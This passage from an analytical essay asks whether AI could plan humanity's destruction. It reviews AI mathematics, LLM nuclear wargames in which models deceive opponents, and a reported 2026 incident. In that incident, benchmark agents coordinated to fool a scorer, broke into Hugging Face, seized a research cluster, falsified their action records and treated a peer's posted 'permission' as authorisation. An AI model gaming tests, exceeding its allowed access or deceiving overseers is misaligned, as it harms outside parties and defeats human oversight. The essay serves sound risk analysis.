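The benchmark probably underestimates the models, because they had to find proofs and also translate them into Lean. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, according to Epoch AI. The score also went out of date quickly, since people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

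### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI made that release on 6 October 2026. It consisted of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems from most areas of mathematics, written by a model the company had not made public. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, say OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372, or about 234 problems, which is about 6 percent of those the model was given. The real success rate may be higher, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

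People gave the model little help with most of the problems. thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that it usually worked from a single prompt telling it to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Mathematicians have checked only part of this material. Less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. By Leech and colleagues' count, 42 percent of the results had complete Lean proofs by 10 October.

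A Lean proof is strong evidence, but it establishes only the exact statement written in the code. Someone still has to confirm that this statement is the problem mathematicians care about and that the accompanying paper gives the same argument. For example, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge examined OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen nonetheless thinks the code contains a real solution.

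Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown one of them straight in the bin. The 372 results can't all be treated as established yet. But the case for originality depends on only a few being right, and experts have closely examined the most important one.

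That result is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter are complex numbers whose real part lies between 0 and 1. The *Riemann hypothesis*, proposed in 1859, is that this real part is always exactly 1/2. Before October, nobody had excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

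Leech and colleagues note that this result has a Lean proof and that its formal statement is nine lines long, which leaves little room for a mismatch. But the result did not come from OpenAI's usual procedure, and it probably took far more than three hours of computing.

An even bigger result followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's model, had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers, which found every step valid. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* cautioned a few days later that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the formal statement matched the Riemann hypothesis.

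Few people had expected this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A group of forecasters with strong records had estimated a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

### Do the models only recombine?

The quasi-Riemann proof is a good test of the claim that language models can only remix what people have made, because number theorists have worked through its ideas. They had long expected that any proof would need new concepts, but in this proof they found hidden connections between old ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of the techniques came from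 earlier work by Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University.

The proof is clearly creative in Boden's terms. It is new to everyone, it surprised the experts, and Radziwiłł says that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from it. Its creativity is mainly of the combining kind, since the manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. The model also had to explore, because the proof includes a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers that meet certain conditions. But it did not transform number theory by changing the rules number theorists work under.

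Holloway and Marks could therefore say that their description fits this case fairly well. But although "only remixing" sounds modest, here it settled a question that had defeated generations of mathematicians. Dunn and Radziwiłł knew some of the ingredients better than anyone, yet they had not found the combination. So the fact that a model recombines existing ideas doesn't show that its output will contain nothing new to experts.

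Tao's comments on the Riemann hypothesis suggest that important human discoveries can also come from combining existing ideas. He said in March 2026 that people prized such problems because a solution seemed to require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. The second is a form of combination, and mathematicians value it as highly as the first. Adamczewski and Bloom add that a small change in existing methods that everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem, and that experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

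Alpöge's proof is harder to classify because a person contributed to it and nobody fully understands it yet. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. He was working with two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the situation where they might apply. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Alpöge chose the direction, but he wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end. This is evidence that a model can contribute important ideas to a joint project, but not that it would have found the whole proof alone.

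There is also a risk of giving models too much credit. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026, it said in a press release that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The Navier–Stokes solution led to a more serious dispute. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. A result can be new even if its central idea came from someone else, and this is hard to detect when models cite badly.

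These cautions limit how much originality we should credit the models with, but the third premise of the machine version still fails. On at least some checkable problems, machines have produced options that people had not supplied and have worked out their consequences. The results also bear on the human version, which treats people's failure to find a route as evidence that there isn't one. Able people searched for some of these proofs for decades and missed combinations of known ideas, so their failure was poor evidence that no proof existed.

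The comparison with the search for a route to extinction is loose, because far more people have worked on famous mathematical problems than on ways to destroy humanity. With fewer people searching, the failure to find a route is even weaker evidence that none exists. But we know of these missed combinations only because someone eventually found them, so we cannot infer from them how often a long search fails because there is nothing to find.

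### Research ideas without a quick check

The evidence is less favourable to the models when no evaluator or proof-checker can sort good ideas from bad. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran one of the first large comparisons of research ideas from experts and a language model. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, 49 of whom wrote research proposals. The model wrote proposals on the same topics, and other researchers rated all the proposals without knowing which were the model's.

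On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. They rated the model's ideas slightly lower for feasibility, but the sample was too small to establish that difference. At the time, many people took the study as a sign that models could be more original than experts.

In a sequel, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers randomly assigned human and model ideas to 43 other researchers, each of whom spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. When reviewers rated the finished papers, scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. The model's early lead disappeared, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

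Reading the proposals was evidently a bad way to judge them. Some of the model's ideas sounded new and exciting but had problems that appeared only when someone tried them. In mathematics, a checker would have rejected such ideas with little effort, but testing each of these took a researcher several weeks.

The models also repeated themselves. In the 2024 study, the researchers generated about 4,000 ideas on each topic and found that only around 200 were distinct. Jiang, Chai and colleagues found in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that models built by different companies often gave strikingly similar answers to open questions. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, with 50 answers from each, nearly all the answers fell into two groups. Most compared time to a river, and most of the rest compared it to a weaver.

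This sameness limits what anyone can gain by running many copies of a model. A thousand copies that all propose the same plan provide no more ideas than one copy, and defenders who ask their own models the same question may anticipate the plan. But the number of different ideas may depend on the task. Astra disproved problem 74 six times and proved problem 126 four times, and after a first look Adamczewski and Bloom thought each group contained three distinct arguments. A hard problem with a strict test, unlike a request for a metaphor, may push a model away from the obvious answer.

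Comparisons with average people can also overstate how original the models are. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues (2024), in *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models*, used a test in which people name words that are as unrelated to each other as possible. GPT-4 scored higher than the average of 100,000 people, but the more creative half of those people did better on average than any of the models. The test measures how widely someone's associations range, which is only a small part of planning. Still, the comparison with the most creative people is more relevant to danger, because theirs are the ideas defenders already have to worry about.

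All these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, which could not have produced the mathematical results of 2026. So we can't tell from these studies whether newer models do better on questions whose answers can't be checked quickly.

### Would recombination be enough for a dangerous plan?

Recombining existing knowledge would probably be enough for many destructive purposes, since an attacker needs only a combination that defenders have not prepared for. The quasi-Riemann proof shows that a model can find a combination that experts have missed, and the Erdős episode of 2025 shows that a model can also recover useful facts that experts have overlooked. The claim that AI merely rearranges human knowledge is therefore not a reason to think it harmless.

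It is still in doubt whether a model could tell a good plan from a bad one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known defenders of the doom argument, wrote after Alpöge's announcement that the methods behind the proof should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including the work of making AI better at building AI. Understanding AI considers the opposite possibility, that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming, so models that can prove the hardest theorems might still struggle with practical tasks such as planning a wedding.

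Both views allow for rapid progress where tests are reliable, but they differ over how much of a dangerous plan can be tested. A planner could run software or check a calculation in private, but it could not find out in the same way whether a group of people would believe a lie or how a government would respond to an emergency. It could simulate these reactions, but, as with Wiener's war games, the results would be only as accurate as the simulation.

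Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that their benchmark measures whether a model can solve problems Erdős had already posed. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out which intermediate results to prove is often much harder than proving them. Someone planning a complicated operation must likewise work out which smaller problems to solve. The long proofs of 2026 suggest that models can now do some of this, since a 199-page argument needs many intermediate steps that are not in the original question. However, a model that chooses a useless intermediate result in mathematics loses only time, which may not be true of a similar mistake in planning an operation.

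Mistakes in mathematics are also easier to recover from. OpenAI could correct or withdraw its faulty manuscripts the day after it published them. If a plan against people contained an equally serious error, the planner might discover it only when the plan failed, and by then the intended victims would know what the planner had been trying to do.

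## Simulated nuclear crises and the Hugging Face break-in: strategy by language-model agents

Unlike a mathematical problem, an opponent reacts to what you do. Anyone who plans against other people has to guess what they will do, hide some intentions, and change course when the guess is wrong. Researchers can't let a language model practise this on real governments, so they have used wargames, in which the players act as leaders in an invented crisis.

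Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) found in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressively they played depended partly on whether the researchers had them act out a discussion among the players or simply state a decision. The imagined players in these discussions hardly responded to one another, and giving them different backgrounds did not reproduce the differences between real people. These models were poor at imagining other minds, which is a large part of strategy.

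### Payne's nuclear crises

Newer models did better in a longer game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In every turn, a model went through three stages:

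1. It assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do, then chose what it would really do. The two did not have to match.

Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the options, but not the numbers, up to 1,000, that Payne used to measure escalation. In general, the side that took the more drastic action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Payne also gave any choice at the nuclear levels a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning into something more extreme, and only the side responsible knew that this was an accident.

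Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the side with more territory after 12 to 20 turns won. The table leaves out wins in games a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached the level of nuclear use | Average forecasting error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 85 |
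| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 149 |

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games (20 of 21). The figure may be slightly lower, because he counted every action numbered 450 or above as nuclear use, and two of the options in that range only threaten an attack. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that an accident escalated to full-scale war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

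The rules probably explain much of this. A player who conceded lost ground, and nobody in the game died. The briefings also encouraged escalation. One said that whoever struck first would probably survive, and another said that leaders had to consider all options when their regime faced destruction. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but no humans played the game, so he is comparing a game with real crises. His results show that the models tried to win the game. They are much weaker evidence of what the same models would advise a real government to do.

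### Deception and forecasting

The gap between announcements and actions is better evidence of strategy. At low levels of conflict, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. At higher levels, its actions went beyond its announcements in 60 to 70 percent of cases. Its opponents could see its recent record but failed to adjust.

GPT-5.2 produced the most dramatic surprise. It showed restraint for most of a game against Gemini with a 20-turn limit. On turn 18 it announced a nuclear threat but took only conventional action. On turn 19 it chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into full-scale war. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint, though he allows that it may not have planned to. The record would look much the same whether the model had prepared the surprise from the start or had been cautious by training and lost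 its caution as the deadline approached.

It is also uncertain whether the deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play. The games with deadlines used different scenarios from the others, including the two with the most extreme stakes, so the scenarios may have caused part of the change.

The models predicted their opponents fairly well as long as those opponents kept to their habits, though the scoring was lenient. Payne counted a forecast as accurate if it fell within 50 points of the real action, which on his scale is the distance between border raids and all-out conventional war. The largest failures came when an opponent changed its behaviour. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations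 for a real strike, but still forecast only another threat.

These mistakes would matter greatly in a plan against humanity. Claude and Gemini misjudged an opponent that was about to lose everything, and people who realised an AI was trying to destroy them would be in the same position.

### Were the strategies new?

Payne thinks the models probably learned to reason this way from human writing, including the literature on nuclear strategy. Much of their reasoning follows Thomas Schelling, who analysed how a threat becomes credible, and Herman Kahn, who described conflict as a ladder that each side climbs. Payne's prompts used some of Kahn's vocabulary but did not explain his theory.

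Some of the ideas that look most inventive were close to the briefings. Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, an idea known as the madman theory and often associated with Richard Nixon. But the briefing for one of the two leaders already described him as unpredictable in a way that kept his adversaries guessing. Payne replies that the same briefings led to three very different styles of play, and each model kept its style whichever country it led. This suggests that the models contributed something of their own, although it may have been a tendency from their training rather than a new idea.

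Payne makes a stronger claim about Claude, which often threatened to destroy cities but never did so. He suggests that Claude worked out this limit for itself, because its training data contain no explicit rule against destroying cities. Outsiders cannot inspect the data to check this, and Claude could have learned the limit from writing on deterrence theory, where the difference between threatening an attack and carrying it out is central. In Boden's terms, the models combined and explored familiar ideas, and none of Payne's examples is clearly an idea that nobody had before.

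A familiar idea can still defeat an opponent who doesn't recognise it in time, as happened to Claude's opponents. So the game gives some evidence that language models can choose a suitable old strategy and adapt it to the situation without first playing millions of practice games, as AlphaGo Zero did.

Payne's study doesn't show that the models could do this to people. Every opponent was another language model, and every move came from a list, so attacking only required selecting that option. Twenty-one games are also too few to settle much. Payne had the models write their assessments before choosing their actions, which makes it harder for them to invent reasons afterwards, but he could not prove that the written reasoning caused the choices.

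### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of AI agents made plans in real computer systems without being given a list of moves. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string of characters as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. It ran the tests with fewer safeguards than it applies to the models it releases.

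Much of what outsiders know about the agents' conduct comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. In this section, statements about what an agent believed or wanted describe what that reasoning shows, whether or not the agent was aware of anything.

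Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another came from this group. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task found it could leave messages for other agents in a shared internal system and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

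The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret strings without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they obtained each string and reject any that came from cheating. So they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

Some agents targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they thought it might hold records of earlier test runs that would reveal details of the scorer. On 11 July they broke into its systems. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join, and about 700 took part altogether. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for the test answers, but METR saw far more of the evidence.

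### What the agents organised for themselves

The agents formed a group without being told to by anyone at OpenAI, and they divided up the work. One agent with a large computing budget took over the notes of the message board's creator and sent out hundreds of assignments. The recipients often passed parts of their assignments on to other agents. During the attack, other coordinators assigned agents to different parts of the intrusion.

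Some agents also took risks for the group by running experiments that could produce useful information but ruin their own chances. Some looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer. METR found several cases in which such experiments crashed or ended the run of the agent that tried them.

As the group grew, it developed rules. An agent could ask the others to hold off while it worked, or veto a proposal. At least two agents seem to have independently invented personal mailboxes. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically so that the others could tell who had sent them. Human organisations already used all of these practices, but nobody had told the agents to adopt them.

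The arrangements often broke down. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Other agents ignored requests to pause or overwrote one another's work.

The group may look more impressive in METR's account than it was. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. They warned that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about and might exaggerate how well they coordinated. They also found it hard to say how much of the coordination had helped. OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the intrusion separately, so the evidence that the message board and the attack existed doesn't depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgment.

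OpenAI had arguably trained the behaviour into the agents. It trains some agents to work in teams, and it found that unauthorised communication and elaborate cheating both increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Arthur Samuel could reasonably have said that the agents' intentions were subsidiary ones, derived from the goal of passing a test. But deriving intentions from a goal in this way can still lead a machine to a harmful plan that its makers never considered.

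### A campaign based on a false assumption

The agents gained nothing from the break-in, because they were working hard to fool a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its string, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the strings they already had.

The mistake shows these agents' strengths and weaknesses. Most steps in breaking into a computer system can be tested immediately, because an attempt either gives access or doesn't. Models have already been original on mathematics problems that can be checked in a similar way. The agents even found previously unknown software flaws.

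The assumption about the scorer was much harder to test, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, before it could learn anything from the result. The group found an ingenious way to get some information. Agents about to submit left behind programs that would report to the message board when scoring began. A lone agent could not have benefited from this. Yet as far as METR could tell, no agent in the group had discovered by 13 July that the central assumption was wrong.

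A sceptic can take some comfort from this, since much of a plan against humanity would be at least as hard to test. But the false assumption did not make the agents harmless, because it led them to attack a company that had nothing to do with the scorer.

The agents were also inconsistent in considering the consequences for others. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they thought it would help their peers. One wrote that the agents should not harm real systems without authorisation. Another agent then posted permission to proceed and a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if it had been properly authorised. Some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

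The problem extended beyond July's research model. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack nobody had requested in 29.2 percent of runs. The runs were fully simulated, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

### How long a task can models sustain?

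To carry out a long plan, an agent must keep working towards a goal without losing track of it. METR measures something close to this with its *time horizon*, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, which may be very different from the time the model takes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon of GPT-4, released in 2023, at 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

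METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough, and it warned that its June 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. The tasks are mostly in software and related fields, where it is relatively easy to tell whether a model has succeeded. A 16-hour horizon in such work may not carry over to a political campaign or a war.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for a plan with many stages. If each of ten stages had an even chance of success and the planner could not repeat any of them, the plan would succeed about once in a thousand tries. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had better odds because they could repeat a step and hundreds of them were working at once. When an agent's run ended, another could continue from its notes. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar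 ability could not have reached alone, so a single model's time horizon may understate what many copies can do together.

### How alarming was the incident?

OpenAI called the incident a warning shot. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, suggested it might be the last one we get. There are also reasons for a calmer view. The agents used familiar kinds of techniques, they were not trying to destroy anything, and people detected them and shut them out.

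The first of these reasons is true but offers little protection. Human intruders have long used exposed passwords and undiscovered software flaws. The defenders at both companies knew about such methods in general, but they did not know which flaws the agents would find or how the agents would combine them. The human version of the dismissal has a similar weakness, as the missed proofs in mathematics showed.

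The absence of a destructive aim matters more. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. An agent that wanted to cause as much damage as possible would have acted differently, and nothing in the incident suggests that these agents were close to wanting that. But the incident supports the reply that an AI may seek resources whatever its goal. These agents were pursuing a better test score, and some began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group later. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

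The intrusion was also far from a threat to human control in general. The agents depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off, and most of the leading agents stopped running on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. They controlled no factories or weapons and made little attempt to win people over. When one proposed writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected that this would be manipulation.

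Detection was slower than the calm view implies. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed the use of a message board and forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what the agents were doing and let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several such signs. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. OpenAI's own alert came only on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began.

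OpenAI had not applied its usual protections to these tests. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company concluded that the guardrails it uses for released models would have identified the activity as unsafe. It also estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve that monitoring.

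Such monitoring also depends on agents reasoning openly. In July the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even while they were learning to falsify the records of their actions. They seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning. METR found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, all of them apparently small tests.

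## Nuclear chain reactions and mirror bacteria: how well people foresee destructive possibilities

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face but did not work out where they might lead. The human version of the dismissal is reasonable only if people are usually better than that at noticing destructive possibilities. The joined argument assumes that people are bad at inventing such possibilities. Several well-documented cases bear on both assumptions.

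### Rutherford's "moonshine" and Szilard's chain reaction

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association about splitting atoms. According to the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), he said experiments had proved that the hope of releasing the atom's energy was "moonshine". Accounts of his words differ. In one, he limited the claim to the methods and knowledge of the time, while in another he doubted that anyone would ever control atomic energy well enough to make it commercially useful.

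Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in London. He later recalled that the answer came to him as he crossed a street. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates this to the next day, though historians dispute the timing.

His idea relied on neutrons, which can enter an atomic nucleus easily because they have no electric charge for it to repel. If a nucleus of some element broke up when a neutron hit it and released two neutrons, those two could break up two more nuclei, which would release four neutrons, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be about 10^24 neutrons. A large enough lump of such an element could therefore release a huge amount of energy from a tiny start.

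Szilard did not know whether any element behaved like this. His first candidate, beryllium, does not, but a wrong published figure for the mass of helium had misled him. The patent he applied for in 1934 mostly described reactions that would not have worked. He still kept it secret by assigning it to the British Admiralty, because he had read *The World Set Free*, a novel H. G. Wells wrote in 1913 in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities.

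At the end of 1938, scientists in Berlin discovered the missing fact, that uranium nuclei can split. Many physicists still doubted the idea of a chain reaction. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, tells how Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi what he thought of the idea, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Fermi explained that he meant a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent, and Rabi objected that 10 percent was not remote. In December 1942 a team led by Fermi produced a chain reaction at the first attempt. Even after that, Nielsen recounts, Admiral William Leahy assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he was speaking as an expert in explosives.

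The best physicists of 1933 could not have given a convincing way to destroy a city with a single bomb. Their failure would have been poor evidence that no such bomb was possible, because nobody yet knew that uranium could split. But the case also counts in favour of human foresight, since Wells described the weapon and Szilard described the principle years before anyone discovered fission.

### What makes mirror bacteria dangerous

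Biologists had known many of the facts relevant to mirror bacteria for much longer before they put them together. Many molecules come in two forms that, like left and right hands, are mirror images and can't be rotated to match. This property is called chirality. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed.

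Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and everything would have to be reversed at once. On its own, such a cell should work as well as an ordinary bacterium. The danger is in how it would interact with other living things. They recognise and break down molecules largely by shape, and mirror molecules may fit their machinery poorly, as a left hand fits a right-handed glove.

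Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) worked out in *Confronting risks of mirror life* how mirror bacteria might cause harm. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through the skin and the lining of the gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. The immune system often has to cut proteins into pieces before it can produce antibodies, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting. Mirror bacteria might therefore multiply unchecked inside the body. They might also infect a very wide range of species, since they would not need adaptations to each host's defences.

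Outside the body, the viruses that prey on ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them. The article compares them to an invasive species with few natural enemies. It cannot rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. That would be an immense catastrophe, but it would not necessarily kill every human.

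Some of the 38 authors had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala had worked towards making mirror cells before she came to fear them, as Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports. Most of the group at first doubted that the risk was serious. They eventually recommended that nobody create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders not support attempts to make them. They did not want to restrict other research on mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as medicines.

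### Objections to the warning

The most obvious objection is that mirror bacteria would starve, because much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. Adamala and colleagues accept that this could put the bacteria at a disadvantage, but reply that some nutrients have no handedness and that many natural environments contain enough of these for common bacteria to grow.

Another objection is that scientists could make the cells dependent on something found only in a laboratory. The group answers that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, or someone could deliberately remove it. New antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but the group doubts that anyone could deploy such defences across whole ecosystems.

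These replies are plausible, but nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle the matter. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse call the risks uncertain and conclude that it is best not to find out. The group invited criticism, and *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* mentions plans for meetings in Britain and Singapore where researchers would scrutinise the findings.

Scientists also disagree about how urgent the problem is. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years before anyone could build such a cell, and quotes Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and one of the 38, as saying that it is probably some way off. Two of his co-authors estimated 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health.

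No mirror bacteria exist, and the warning about them could turn out to be exaggerated, so we can't yet count them as a real danger that experts missed. The case does show that able scientists pursued a goal for years before anyone thoroughly examined whether reaching it might be disastrous. A few people had raised the issue earlier, but a full analysis needed immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and synthetic biologists to pool what they knew.

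In Boden's terms, this was combinational creativity. But a proof-checker can't confirm a prediction about how an unknown organism would affect the world's ecosystems.

### The hijackings that officials had imagined

People can also think of a danger and then dismiss it. The 9/11 Commission's chapter *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) puts imagination first among four kinds of failure that the attacks revealed, but also says of a suicide hijacking that "the possibility was imaginable, and imagined".

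The chapter gives many examples. In 1995 a man involved in a plot against airliners told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into the headquarters of the CIA. In 1998 American intelligence received an uncorroborated report that a group hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. That year Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran an exercise in which terrorists flew a jet full of explosives towards Washington. Planners of another exercise considered having a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon but dropped the idea, partly because they thought it was too unrealistic.

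The clearest example is an August 1999 paper by analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration. They listed a suicide hijacking among the main ways Osama bin Laden's followers might attack, but judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. The analysts understood the method well enough but were wrong about what the attackers wanted.

The second premise of the human version is that people have failed to describe a *convincing* route, but whether a route convinces someone depends partly on what that person already assumes. The analysts of 1999 had a correct description of the method and rejected it because of a false assumption about motive. A sceptic who finds every proposed route to extinction unconvincing might be making a similar mistake, for instance by assuming that an AI would have to hate people before it could harm them.

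In fairness to the officials, Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among many, because the government received tens of thousands of warnings about terrorism, probably hundreds of thousands. Officials could not have acted on them all, and most were false. Clarke himself underestimated the danger. A week before the attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people, he asked the national security adviser to imagine the day after a strike that had killed hundreds of Americans.

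The Commission also described a more disciplined way to search. Intelligence analysts had developed it after Pearl Harbor:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify the signs that would accompany the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs where feasible.
4. Set up defences that would stop the attack or at least give earlier warning.

The Commission found little evidence that anyone had regularly applied this method to al-Qaeda, except to its efforts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Failing to find a danger is much better evidence of safety after such a search than when nobody has looked carefully. RAND's study of three possible routes to extinction is one of the few attempts to look carefully in the case of AI.

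### The fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

The physicists who designed the first atomic bombs imagined a catastrophe that turned out to be impossible. They wondered whether an explosion might heat the air so much that its nitrogen nuclei would react with one another, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction through the entire atmosphere.

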